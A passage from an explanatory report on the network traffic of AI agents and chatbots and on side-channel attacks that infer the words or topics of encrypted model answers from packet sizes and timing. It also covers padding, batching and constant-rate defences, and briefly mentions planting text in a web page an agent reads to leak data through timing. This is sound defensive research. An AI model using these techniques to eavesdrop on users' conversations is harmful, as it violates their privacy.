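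The overhead depends on the service's message format and how many tokens it puts in each piece, so it could be much lower for other services. The length of the context matters too. At these rates, an agent that resent its whole context would still send about six times as much data as it received for a request of 120,000 tokens and an answer of 214, the typical values in the coding logs.

Bouazizi also reports direct measurements of a personal-assistant agent that ran on a local machine and used a remote model and remote tools. Across 200 tasks, it sent an average of 176 kB per task to the wider network and received 354 kB. These totals include whatever the tools downloaded, as well as the model's answers. The draft 3GPP report had recorded an early finding that an agent sends more data than it receives, but Bouazizi points out that in the report's own measurements, this agent received about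 twice as much as it sent.

The connection between the user's program and the same assistant was far more lopsided, with 4 kB sent and 50 kB received per task. In the test, this connection stayed inside one machine. If the assistant ran on a remote server, the user's internet provider would probably see similar traffic instead of the agent's own, and that traffic would look much more like ordinary browsing.

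Agents also take inputs other than text. Across all the 3GPP scenarios, the ratio of data sent to data received spanned more than six orders of magnitude, from image generation, where a short prompt is sent and a large file comes back, to video analysis, where a large file is sent and a short answer comes back. The direction in which most data flows may help describe a known agent, but it is a poor way to define agents in general.

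### Compression, stored conversations and parallel calls

The worked example assumes that the agent sends its full context as plain text, one call at a time, but software can differ on each of these points.

HTTP, the protocol for web requests, lets a client compress the body of a request before TLS encrypts it. If compression cut every request in the example to a third of its size, the total would fall from 2.32 MB to about 770 kB. The requests would still grow from turn to turn, because each one resends the old material and the client compresses each one separately. Request sizes would indicate the number of tokens less exactly, since repetitive code shrinks more than random identifiers do. In the 3GPP tests, the relation between request bytes and tokens was almost perfectly linear, at a rate typical of uncompressed text, but it is unclear how many agents compress their requests.

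Model providers cache repeated prompts to avoid processing the same text again. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the cache covered 95.7% of all input tokens. But Bouazizi notes that the client may still send those tokens over the network, so a cached request can be as large as an uncached one.

Storing the conversation on the server changes the traffic far more. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* describes how to do this while keeping one connection open for a whole task. Each later request contains only the new items, such as a tool's result, and a reference to the previous answer. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes the same arrangement for its models. In the example, the first request would still be 40 kB, but the other 19 would be about 6.8 kB each. The total would fall to 169 kB, one-fourteenth of the original, and the requests would no longer grow steadily.

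The actual saving would be smaller if the agent repeats its tool descriptions with every request, as OpenAI's sample code does. The pattern of request, answer and pause would remain but run somewhat faster, since OpenAI reports that tasks with 20 or more tool calls finish up to about 40% sooner. An observer might learn the size of each tool result more easily, because the result would no longer be sent together with a long history. If the server loses the stored state and the customer has not allowed it to keep a copy, the agent may have to resend the full context, which would appear as a sudden large request.

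When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, many agents replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in 9.7% of sessions, counting only cases where the context shrank by at least 64,000 tokens. If an agent resends the whole conversation each time, the next request is then at least 256 kB smaller, and requests start growing again. This sawtooth in request size would be a fairly distinctive sign of a long-running agent. If the server stores and compacts the conversation, the client's requests stay small and the sawtooth doesn't appear.

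Parallel tool calls can make turns harder to distinguish. A model may call several tools at once, so several tool connections are active at the same time but only one larger request to the model follows. This was uncommon in both sets of logs. The MCP tasks always made their calls one after another, even when the calls were independent, and the coding agents averaged 1.2 tool calls per turn.

An agent that runs several model conversations at once is harder to follow. Three loops like the one in the example would send a request every 3.3 seconds on average, and one loop's answer would often arrive during another's pause. Whether an observer can separate the loops depends on whether they share a connection. Open Responses, an open specification for model services, allows only one answer at a time on each WebSocket connection and advises clients to open more connections for parallel work, so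 each loop would have its own flow. OpenAI lets up to 16 answers share a single connection, where their pieces can arrive interleaved.

### AI flows on live networks

Cisco, working with Opanga Networks, has published one of the few comparisons of AI traffic with ordinary web traffic on internet providers' live networks. The study used one of Cisco's own monitoring products.

| | AI flows | Other web flows |
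|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 1,292 ms | 643 ms |
| Median rate | 338 kbps | 3,803 kbps |
| Flows with more data sent than received | 9% | about 0.5% |
| Median ratio of data received to data sent | 21 | 145 |

Cisco attributes the longer duration and lower rate to token-by-token generation, whereas a web server can send a stored file as fast as the network allows. The larger upstream share is consistent with clients sending context with each prompt. Almost half of the AI flows, and 57% of their volume, used QUIC, so an observer who analyzes only TCP connections would miss this traffic.

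These numbers cover all traffic to and from models, including people chatting in a browser, and agents were probably a small part of it. The median AI flow lasted 1.3 seconds, which is shorter than one 7-second answer in the worked example. An agent that kept a single connection open for all 20 turns would produce a flow lasting more than three minutes. Many of the short flows may come from the web pages around the chatbot. In *MINT* (2026), a study of generative-AI traffic, a program that called a model directly used one connection with clearly separated stages, while a browser given the same prompt opened several connections at once and exchanged additional data.

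A median is also a poor measure of the long flows that matter most here. In the 3GPP tests of remote AI services, the median connection lasted 0.71 seconds, but one in twenty lasted more than a minute. Those tests opened new connections for each run, and software that reuses connections would produce longer ones.

Cisco says it identified the AI flows with models trained on tests of AI traffic. If these models relied partly on duration or rate, the selection would account for some of the difference in the table. Identifying flows by server name or address would avoid this problem.

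Cisco sells network equipment and benefits if providers expect AI to strain their networks. In July 2026 one of its chief architects repeated the findings to a US Senate subcommittee and noted that Cisco supplies service providers' core infrastructure (Everson, 2026, *Statement of Bob Everson*). This commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the company's forecast that AI will account for a quarter of network traffic by 2035 than to doubt its measured medians. Even so, independent measurements from other networks would be valuable.

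### Laboratory tests of agents

Cisco's report includes a separate laboratory test of one agent on one task. The company asked Open Deep Research, a research agent from the software firm LangChain, to gather public information about Cisco, including news, partnerships and executives' biographies. The agent used an OpenAI model and consulted 44 sources through a web proxy. The task generated 26.8 MB of traffic. Cisco describes this as 450% more than a person would have produced by hand.

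According to the report's summary, about 70% of the agent's traffic was inference, meaning the exchange with the model. In the detailed account, the 70% is a share of only the traffic added by using an agent instead of a person, which would make inference a little under 60% of the total. Either way, most of the data passed between the agent and the model, and the rest came from the web. The test is best treated as an illustration because it used a single task and an estimated human baseline.

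Agents also differ in pace. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the web requests of six agents. ChatGPT's requests had the most irregular gaps between them, while Gemini's came slowly but at even intervals. These differences help distinguish one agent from another, but they also make it less likely that a single timing pattern fits all agents.

Nair and Kurup (2026), two engineers at Comcast, a US internet provider, tried to reproduce Cisco's pattern in a small experiment. Their paper, *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, proposes that routers give agent traffic its own priority class and check that traffic claiming this priority behaves accordingly. They wrote programs that imitated agents, people browsing and bulk file transfers, and ran 60 sessions of each over network sockets (the interface through which programs send data) on one machine. The agent sessions lasted 0.50 seconds on average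 and the simulated browsing sessions 0.25. Four of the 60 agent sessions (6.7%) were strongly upstream-heavy, and none of the others were.

The agreement with Cisco's figures is weak evidence, because the engineers designed the traffic and based their idea of how agents behave on Cisco's statistics. They acknowledge that the result follows partly from this design and present it only as a check on the direction of the differences. The traffic was generated without a language model, and half a second is much shorter than a normal turn.

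Their later tests are more informative about timing. In the socket experiment, the simulated agents' packets arrived at more even intervals than the simulated people's, and this difference persisted on a network without delay. When an agent flow and a human flow were compared at random, the agent's packets were more evenly spaced in 88 to 89% of cases. This fell to 40 to 44% with a round trip of 20 to 80 milliseconds, and to between 22 and 27% at 150 milliseconds, where chance would give 50%. Because delay reversed the pattern, an observer who learned to recognize agents by their even timing on a short path could mistake people for agents on a long one.

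Congestion also distorts the pattern. Nair and Kurup ran two working agent programs with a simulated model over a 20 Mbit/s link shared with large file transfers. Each model call spent about 0.9 seconds in the network, compared with 0.09 seconds when the link was free. That delay has little effect on a ten-second turn, but it could considerably change the rhythm of a run of quick tool calls with a request every second or two.

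## How can packet sizes and timing give away the words of an encrypted answer?

Researchers have used the sizes and arrival times of the small messages in a streamed answer to guess what chatbots wrote, sometimes exactly. Their success rates depend heavily on how they defined success and how much the observer knew beforehand.

### From record lengths to token lengths

Suppose a service sends each token in its own record, with 170 bytes of fixed overhead for formatting, identifiers and encryption. A character of plain English text takes up one byte, so an on-path observer who sees records of 171, 176 and 175 bytes can subtract 170 from each and learn that the tokens have 1, 6 and 5 characters. The observer can measure the overhead by opening an account with the same service and inspecting their own traffic, or estimate it by assuming that the smallest record holds a single character.

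In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe this side channel (an unintended source of information) in AI assistants. In the services they attacked, each message repeated the whole answer so far and added the newest token. Subtracting the size of one message from the size of the next therefore gave the length of the new token, because the overhead cancelled out.

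Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows the simpler case in real traffic. The company's engineers asked a model about Portugal and recorded the reply. The packet carrying the token "Port" was 95 bytes long and the next, carrying "ug", was 93 bytes, so each packet had 91 bytes of overhead.

Geoff McDonald of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025) that tokens are usually one to seven characters long and average about four and a half in English. A token normally includes the space before the word, so "think" counts as six characters and "a" as two. A one-character token is therefore almost certainly a punctuation mark, unless it is the first word of the answer, which has no space before it. An observer can use these marks to divide the sequence of tokens roughly into sentences. *NetEcho* (2025) points out that if the server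 puts several tokens into one packet, the observer sees only their combined length.

### Why lengths narrow the choice of words

The lengths 1, 6 and 5 fit "I think that", "I agree with" and "A small bird", but not "I was there" or "We think that". Many candidates usually remain. Weiss and colleagues give the example of "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences.

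Most of these sentences are ones that nobody would write, and a language model can estimate how likely each is. For any text that fits the lengths exactly,

P(text | lengths) = P(text) / Σ P(every text with those lengths)

and for any other text the probability is zero. Suppose, to invent some figures, that "I think that" opens one answer in 200, "I agree with" one in 1,000 and "A small bird" one in a million, and that nothing else fits. The three probabilities become 83%, 17% and 0.02%. The lengths removed everything that didn't fit, and ordinary plausibility ranked the rest.

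Context improves the ranking, because if the previous sentence was about itch cream, the next one probably is too. But no method can resolve every ambiguity. For example, "I need more details about your rash." and "I need some details about your rash." both produce the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1.

### How Weiss and colleagues reconstructed answers

The team captured encrypted answers from ChatGPT in the browser, OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots, OpenAI's API (the interface other programs use to call a model) and Microsoft's Copilot. They found the start of each answer by looking for messages that grew steadily longer.

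The researchers didn't need captured traffic to train a reconstruction model, because anyone can compute token lengths from plain text. They took the first answer from each of 570,000 general-inquiry dialogues in UltraChat, a public collection generated with GPT-4 Turbo, and set aside 10,000 answers for validation and 10,000 for testing. They cut every answer into segments of roughly a sentence and trained T5, a language model often used for translation, to turn a list of lengths into words. They trained one copy of T5 only on opening segments and another on later segments. The second copy also received the text of the preceding segment, which in an attack is the reconstruction so far. During an attack, each copy produces several guesses, and the program keeps the one the model gives the highest probability.

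A separate copy of the model handles opening segments because assistants tend to begin with stock phrases, such as a promise of "a simple and classic recipe". These segments were also by far the easiest to reconstruct.

| Result on the test answers | Opening segment | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 ("topic inferred") | 53% | 38% |
| Similarity above 0.9 ("accurately reconstructed") | 27% | 9% |
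| Identical to the last character | 13% | 1% |

Weiss and colleagues write in their paper's summary that the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, but both figures refer to the opening segments of responses. They reported 29% and 55% in a preprint, and people still cite those numbers. For the final version, they removed test questions that closely resembled questions in the training data.

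The similarity score comes from a separate model that compares the meaning of two sentences, with 1 for a perfect match. To set a threshold for success, the team showed 100 people 50 pairs of sentences and asked whether the reconstructions captured the content or topic of the originals. Most said yes when the score was above about 0.5. This is a generous standard. One reconstruction changed a warning that alcohol can harm liver function into a warning that it can harm sleep patterns, and scored 0.66. Another changed foods that help with mental focus and productivity into foods that help with weight loss and inflammation, and still passed with 0.53. An observer would learn from either that the user had asked about health, but would be wrong about the specific concern.

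Free text has no obvious chance level. The closest baseline is GPT-4, which solved the puzzle from a written prompt in 0.07% of cases. A version of T5 trained on ordinary web pages reached 5%, so most of the attack's success came from training on the target assistant's writing. On questions about topics outside the training data, the success rate for opening segments fell from 53% to 28%.

The attack inferred the topic of 38% of opening segments from ChatGPT in the browser, 53% from the marketplace and 41% from Copilot. The rate for the API was only 18%, because the API sent tokens in pairs. All four rates are for captured traffic without the extra grouping of tokens that OpenAI's servers often applied in the daytime. The API rate is the most relevant to agents, which typically reach their models through an API.

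Cloudflare's engineers tried the attack with the team's own materials. They reproduced the supplied examples, but accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. They also noted that an observer cannot check a guess against the real text, so a nearly perfect guess and a nearly worthless one can look equally convincing. Several providers have since disguised their token lengths, and *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of deliberately marked agent traffic, describes the original attack as ineffective under current conditions.

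### Generation speed that depends on the content

Disguising lengths doesn't change when each token arrives. In its simplest form, a language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so the pauses between tokens would reveal little. But providers save time and money with methods that do less computation when the next words are easy to predict. With these methods, a model can continue "1 + 2 =" faster than "log(53.5) =" because the answer is easier to predict.

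Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up text generation. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects and continues from there. Predictable passages therefore come out faster than surprising ones.

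Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, first checked whether commercial services answered easy requests faster than hard ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was no faster on easy requests, such as counting to 100, than on hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, answered the easy requests twice as fast as the hard ones.

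They then tried to tell apart two known requests, one for the first 50 numbers in order and one for 50 random numbers. They recorded each request 250 times, fitted a statistical model to the pauses, and tested it on 500 new recordings. With GPT-3.5, the statistical model was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same attack was at first only 60% accurate on Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the pauses between packets no longer matched the pauses between tokens. But each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size showed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouped tokens, accuracy rose to 100%.

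More realistic tests gave weaker results. On ChatGPT's website, using both packet sizes and timing, their classifier identified which of ten languages an answer was in 48 to 49% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It distinguished medical questions from programming questions 79 to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recognizing a topic, which McDonald and Bar Or also set out to do, requires much less detail than reconstructing a sentence.

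The timing patterns also go out of date. Over a month of tests, the attack worked well on GPT-3.5 until its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Accuracy declined gradually on GPT-4 and held steady on Claude. An observer would have to keep collecting new samples from each service, and would still learn only which of a few expected possibilities is most likely. The pauses can also help identify the model, according to earlier work that Pouryousef and colleagues review.

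### Total answer time as a count of tokens

When a service doesn't stream, the whole answer arrives at once and there are no pauses to measure. The observer can still time the wait between request and answer, and estimate the number of tokens by rearranging the latency formula given earlier:

number of output tokens ≈ (latency − time to first token) / time per output token

If an answer takes 7 seconds, the first token takes 1 second and each later token takes 20 milliseconds, the answer has about 300 tokens. Packet sizes show its length in bytes. If the length is 1,200 bytes, the text averages about 4 bytes per token. An answer of the same size that took 13 seconds would have about 600 tokens and average only about 2 bytes per token.

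Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this ratio and the length of the translation relative to the original to work out which language a user was translating into. Models split some languages into many more tokens than others. In one of the three translation models they tested, Korean needed about twice as many tokens as other languages. They measured both quantities for 1,000 sample requests per language, then observed 50 requests from a user who always translated from English into the same language.

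With the models on a cloud server in Oregon and the user in Ohio, the method was right 76 to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with roughly 8 to 11% for guessing. It was almost always right about Chinese and Russian but often confused Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Its accuracy also depended on using 50 requests. With a single request, accuracy for one of the models was only 48%, even when the researchers used the exact token count instead of the time.

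Another experiment tested models that sort a text into one of two classes and explain the decision. The explanations tend to be longer for one class than for the other, so the time a model takes to answer is a clue to its decision. Over the internet, the researchers inferred GPT-4o's decision correctly in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They had made the task easier by giving the model example explanations that exaggerated the difference in length. With example explanations of equal length, they inferred a smaller open model's decision correctly in only 63 to 67% of cases, again using exact token counts.

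Timing indicates the token count much less reliably on a busy commercial service than in a laboratory. The correlation between time and tokens was at least 0.987 on Zhang and colleagues' own machines but 0.37 for GPT-4o, where the time per token varied by more than a factor of two. To compensate, they sent their own requests every minute to estimate the server's current speed. They also assumed that the observer knew which task the model was performing, and their own servers handled only one request at a time.

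### Correct guesses that arrive together

Speculative decoding can show in packet sizes as well as in speed. When the draft is right, the server has several tokens ready at once and may send them in one packet, whereas a wrong draft leaves it with only one token to send. An answer might arrive in groups of 1, 4, 1, 1 and 5 tokens, depending on which parts of the text were easy to predict.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether this sequence could reveal which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They recorded the answer to each question up to 30 times, trained a random forest on the packet sizes and tested it on new recordings of the same questions. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows the results for four kinds of speculative decoding at two values of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses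 words.

| Method | Source of the draft | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Phrases from a store of past text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases the model wrote earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Higher temperatures make answers to the same question differ more, which makes the pattern harder to recognize for every method except REST. Rewording the questions lowers accuracy much more. When the classifier was trained on the original questions and tested on paraphrases, its best accuracy was 19% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. When it was trained on a list of common illnesses instead of the real questions, it named an illness with symptoms similar to the right one in 23 to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing.

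The EAGLE test ran over a real connection, with the server more than 1,500 miles from the user. On the same questions, the team also tried a classifier that used only the arrival times of tokens, as Carlini and Nasr did. It reached 14.4%, compared with 77.6% for packet sizes, and fell to 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server. Both signals have the same cause, but packet size reveals it far more reliably. Padding every token to the same length would defeat the method of Weiss and colleagues but only partly defeat the method tested here, because a packet's size would still reveal how many tokens it held.

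### What this means for agents

Many agent calls are not streamed, because a program that needs a complete tool call before it can act gains little from receiving part of it early. An observer of such a call sees only its total size and total time, which is enough for the kind of inference that Zhang and colleagues made but not for reconstructing words. Even that inference may be less accurate with models that reason before they answer. If the provider doesn't send the reasoning, it adds to the waiting time but not to the size of the answer.

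Agents that do stream may still reveal less than a chatbot. By default, Anthropic's servers hold back each argument of a tool call, such as a file's new contents, until it is complete and they have checked its format. The arrival times of the pieces therefore don't follow the pace at which the model wrote them. The pieces also don't have to match words, and an example in an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation shows a search query arriving in fragments such as "eatur". Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes an option that skips the wait and the format check for developers who want less delay. Other providers may handle tool calls differently.

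The content also differs from the chat text that Weiss and colleagues trained on. Code is full of brackets and quotation marks, so tokens of length one no longer mark the ends of sentences. File names, customer numbers and passwords are hard to guess from context. The success rate of reconstruction fell by almost half on unfamiliar topics in ordinary English, and it would probably fall further on a database query.

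The repetitive structure of tool calls could help an observer. An agent may have only twenty tools, and each call has to use the tool's exact name and the same field names every time. To work out which tool the model chose, the observer would pick from a small set of known possibilities, the kind of problem on which Wei and colleagues did best. However, an agent's context grows with every turn, so it rarely sends the same prompt twice, and the results with reworded questions suggest that accuracy falls quickly when prompts change. The observer would also need examples from the right software. Canale and Soulis list the need to train separate models for each agent and each provider among the main drawbacks of traffic analysis.

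Agents create another opening because they read text that outsiders wrote. Carlini and Nasr showed that an attacker could recover details such as phone numbers from open-source systems by timing the answers, if the attacker could add text to a user's prompt and make the user's software send it many times. An attacker might be able to add such text through a web page that an agent visits. This requires more than watching traffic, and whether it would work against a real agent is conjecture.

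The prose that agents write for people, such as a progress report streamed to a user's screen, is probably the text most exposed to reconstruction. It resembles the chat answers in the tests, and it crosses the user's own internet connection when the agent runs on a remote server.

None of these four studies tried to reconstruct code or tool arguments, and the commercial models they attacked have since been replaced. A useful experiment would record the streamed calls of current agents, with the providers' protections switched on, and count how many commands an observer could recover exactly. Similarity scores would be a poor measure, because a reconstruction that confused "create" with "delete", which has the same number of letters, could score well while reporting the opposite of what the agent did.

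## Can an observer learn the topic of a conversation, and do providers' countermeasures prevent it?

In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or showed that an observer could often tell from encrypted traffic whether a conversation with a commercial model was about a particular narrow topic. Several providers responded by changing how they stream answers. These changes make the attack harder, but there are few measurements of how much.

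### One topic against thousands of others

In the Whisper Leak study, the target topic was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or had a language model write 100 ways of asking about it, and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, for up to 21,716 conversations per model. They also inserted extra spaces at random in every question to prevent cached answers, which would have distorted the timing. They later said in an interview that collecting the data for one model took about a week.

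For each answer, the researchers recorded the size of every TLS record and the time since the previous one, and trained three kinds of classifier on these sequences. The first, LightGBM, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The third was a version of BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. For BERT, they sorted the sizes and times into 50 ranges each and treated each range as a word. They trained the classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20.

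Each classifier ranks the test conversations from most to least suspicious. The AUPRC, the summary score described earlier, is roughly the average of the precision at each target conversation's place in the ranking. If a test has four target conversations and four others, and the targets come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th, the precision at those places is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which averages 83%. Random ranking would score a little under 50% in the Whisper Leak tests, where nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering.

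The table shows the best result for six of the models. A message here is one streamed piece of an answer.

| Model | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Times only | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
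| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

McDonald and Bar Or write that the attack scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models, but in their own results it did so on only 12, and 17 were above 97%. Nova Lite was the most resistant. When a service sent tokens one at a time, sizes alone were usually almost enough to identify the topic. When it sent larger groups, timing could be just as useful, and for Claude 3 Haiku using both worked far better than using either alone. Scores also depended on which company hosted the model, with GPT-4o mini at 98.6% on OpenAI's service and 93.4% on Microsoft's.

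The classifiers used more than the length of the answer. In live trials, one recognized the topic while the answer was still arriving.

### How solid is the claim of 100% precision?

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an observer would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 of the models, they concluded that the observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight models, the observer could find half of them.

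These figures are projections from a much smaller test. The calculation is

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags. The published results imply that each test had about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the full set. One false alarm among 2,343 is equivalent to 4.27 in 10,000. At 50% recall, the projected precision is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%, which is exactly the figure reported for four of the models. So "100%" means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of this size, and a single one would have brought the estimate down to about a tenth.

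Finding no false alarms in 2,343 unrelated conversations is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as 3/2,343 at 95% confidence, or about 13 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations. At that rate, precision would be only 1.5% at 20% recall. Showing that precision was at least 90% would take about 1.35 million unrelated conversations without a false alarm. Microsoft acknowledged in its announcement that the volume and diversity of the data limited these estimates.

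The choice of topic probably helped the classifiers too. Many of the 100 phrasings are close variants of "Is money laundering illegal?", so their answers are likely to resemble one another, while few of the Quora questions would produce a similar answer. A harder test would require the classifiers to distinguish money laundering from tax evasion, insider trading and other legal questions. Bar Or tried something similar informally, asking about money and about laundry machines, and the classifier correctly flagged neither. But an observer interested in a broad subject such as political dissent would have to recognize many different questions and answers.

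McDonald and Bar Or consider their results a lower bound because a real observer could collect more data. They recorded 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, and all three classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. An observer could also combine several conversations from one user. However, the recordings came from cloud machines and covered single questions, each with a known start and end. The observer must also choose the topic in advance and may need a separate classifier for every model.

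A broader test gave weaker results. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to sort prompts into six categories, including summarization, code generation and mathematical reasoning. Their classifiers used only the traffic from the model to the user and correctly categorized 67.4% of prompts not used in training, compared with 16.7% by chance. They most often confused code with mathematics, since both tend to produce answers with many steps.

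### Padding, batching and fake messages

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | Service | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected messages | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

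Random padding adds a string of random length to each streamed message, and the user's software discards it. This hides the length of any one token well, but the noise partly averages out over a long answer. If the server adds between 0 and 30 characters to every token, the padding has a standard deviation of about 9 characters, enough to mask a word of four or five. Over an answer of 300 tokens, the total padding has a standard deviation of about 155 characters, while the text itself is about 1,350 characters long. An observer who knows the padding rule can subtract the expected amount and estimate the answer's length to within roughly 11%. Padding also doesn't change the number or timing of the messages.

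McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on live traffic recorded with the feature on and off. They judged that the remaining risk was probably no longer practical. The main study gives this some support, since the attack on Microsoft's unprotected GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% but had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. The measured benefit of padding is uncertain, though, because the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on the unprotected model in the main study and 97.5% in the padding test, a larger difference than padding made. The two tests may have balanced their data differently, which can shift the score.

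Batching sends several tokens together, so the observer sees fewer messages and only the combined length of each group. It also adds a short delay. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, the first token in a batch of five waits 80 milliseconds for the other four. McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching by merging messages in their recordings, and five tokens per batch removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. They couldn't explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. Batching by real services did not always prevent the attack, which still scored 99.1% on Qwen2.5 Plus. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably batched tokens for engineering reasons rather than for privacy.

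The third method injects fake messages of realistic size at random moments. This doesn't delay real tokens, but it typically makes total traffic two to three times as large. In simulations that used message sizes alone, it cut the score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%, but the score for Gemini 1.5 Flash rose slightly, from 81.0% to 81.7%.

None of these tests measured all three methods together. In the interview, McDonald advised providers to combine random padding with batches of about ten tokens. Bar Or preferred that providers not stream at all when users can wait for the full answer.

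### Defenses with stronger guarantees

Constant-rate sending removes the traffic pattern instead of adding noise to it. The sender transmits fixed-size records at fixed intervals and fills them with dummy data when it has nothing to send. If the sender never stops or changes speed, the observer learns only that a connection exists.

Sending fixed-size records at a constant rate may be practical for a chatbot while an answer is arriving. A 500-byte record every 20 milliseconds is 25 kB per second, or 150 kB for a six-second answer of 300 tokens. At the 398 to 440 bytes per token in the 3GPP measurements, the same answer would take about 120 to 130 kB without this protection.

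Sending at a constant rate would take much more data with an agent. To hide the pauses while tools run, both sides would have to keep sending at 25 kB per second, which comes to about 2.2 GB a day in each direction. At that rate, the 480 kB request typical of the coding sessions described earlier would take 19 seconds to send. Cutting that to one second would require sending 480 kB per second at all times, or about 41 GB a day in each direction.

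Differentially private shaping is a compromise that hides traffic behind a measured amount of randomness. NetShaper, a system that McDonald and Bar Or review, adjusts both packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. It runs as a separate component between the application and the network, so one installation can protect several programs. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that for any two sufficiently similar streams of traffic, x and y, and any observation S,

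P(S | x) ≤ e^ε × P(S | y)

A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually requires more dummy traffic or delay. With ε = 1, any observation is at most about 2.7 times as likely under one stream as under the other. An observer who put the odds of a certain topic at 1 in 10,000 could raise them to at most about 2.7 in 10,000, however good the classifier. Random padding has no such limit, so a better classifier may extract more information than today's can.

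The guarantee covers only streams that count as similar under the chosen settings, and it weakens as the observer collects more intervals, so an agent that runs all day needs more noise than a short chat. McDonald and Bar Or tested neither of these approaches. They preferred injected messages to constant-rate sending because injection does not delay the real tokens.

### NetEcho's attempt to recover whole conversations

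*NetEcho* describes a more ambitious attack, meant to recover both the user's prompt and the model's answer from services with some protection. The attack assumes that the observer knows which application the victim uses, has an account on it, and can send it thousands of similar questions beforehand.

The attack uses the number of tokens that arrive together and the length of their text. A classifier first predicts the topic, and the attacker's program looks up earlier conversations on that topic with similar traffic. A local language model then writes an answer that fits the observed lengths, and a second model predicts the prompt. The program sends the most likely prompts to the real service, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

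The researchers tested medical questionnaires and clauses from legal contracts, with ten topics in each set. GPT-4o's API sent about two tokens per message, and the classifier identified the right topic in 73.0% of medical cases and 80.7% of legal ones, compared with 10% by chance. With 100 legal topics of very unequal frequency, it was still right about 80% of the time. Batching tokens in pairs did not protect these conversations well.

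The claim of full recovery is weaker. The researchers counted a conversation as recovered if its similarity to the original reached 50%, and reported success in about 95% of cases. But the medical prompts all followed a similar template. Prompts that the program had only looked up scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, and the score for GPT-4o's API was still 0.94 after the full process.

Similarity of spelling is a stricter test, and by this measure the attack did extract information. For medical answers, the looked-up text scored 0.32, where 1 means identical. The reconstructed text scored 0.47 for the API and 0.85 for a web chatbot built on GPT-4o, where individual token lengths were visible. Attacking 1,200 conversations cost only about $55 in service fees and took 150 hours of GPU time.

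*NetEcho* mostly bypassed padding rather than defeating it. In the padded set-ups, the model's server added padding, but the website in front of it removed the padding and streamed the text to the user token by token. An observer near the user saw the unpadded stream, so each connection needs its own protection. The same problem could easily arise with a remote agent if its operator receives a padded answer from the model provider and then streams a progress report to the customer's browser without padding.

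The researchers surveyed seven kinds of deployment and attacked six. They left out the chatbot websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the only kind with full protection. An observer of those sites saw only packets of several thousand bytes. When the researchers simulated padding that reached the user, topic recognition for GPT-4o fell to 10 or 11%, about the same as guessing. For DeepSeek's API, it was still 73% on medical conversations and 54% on legal ones. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at a time, and the size of each group still depended on the text.

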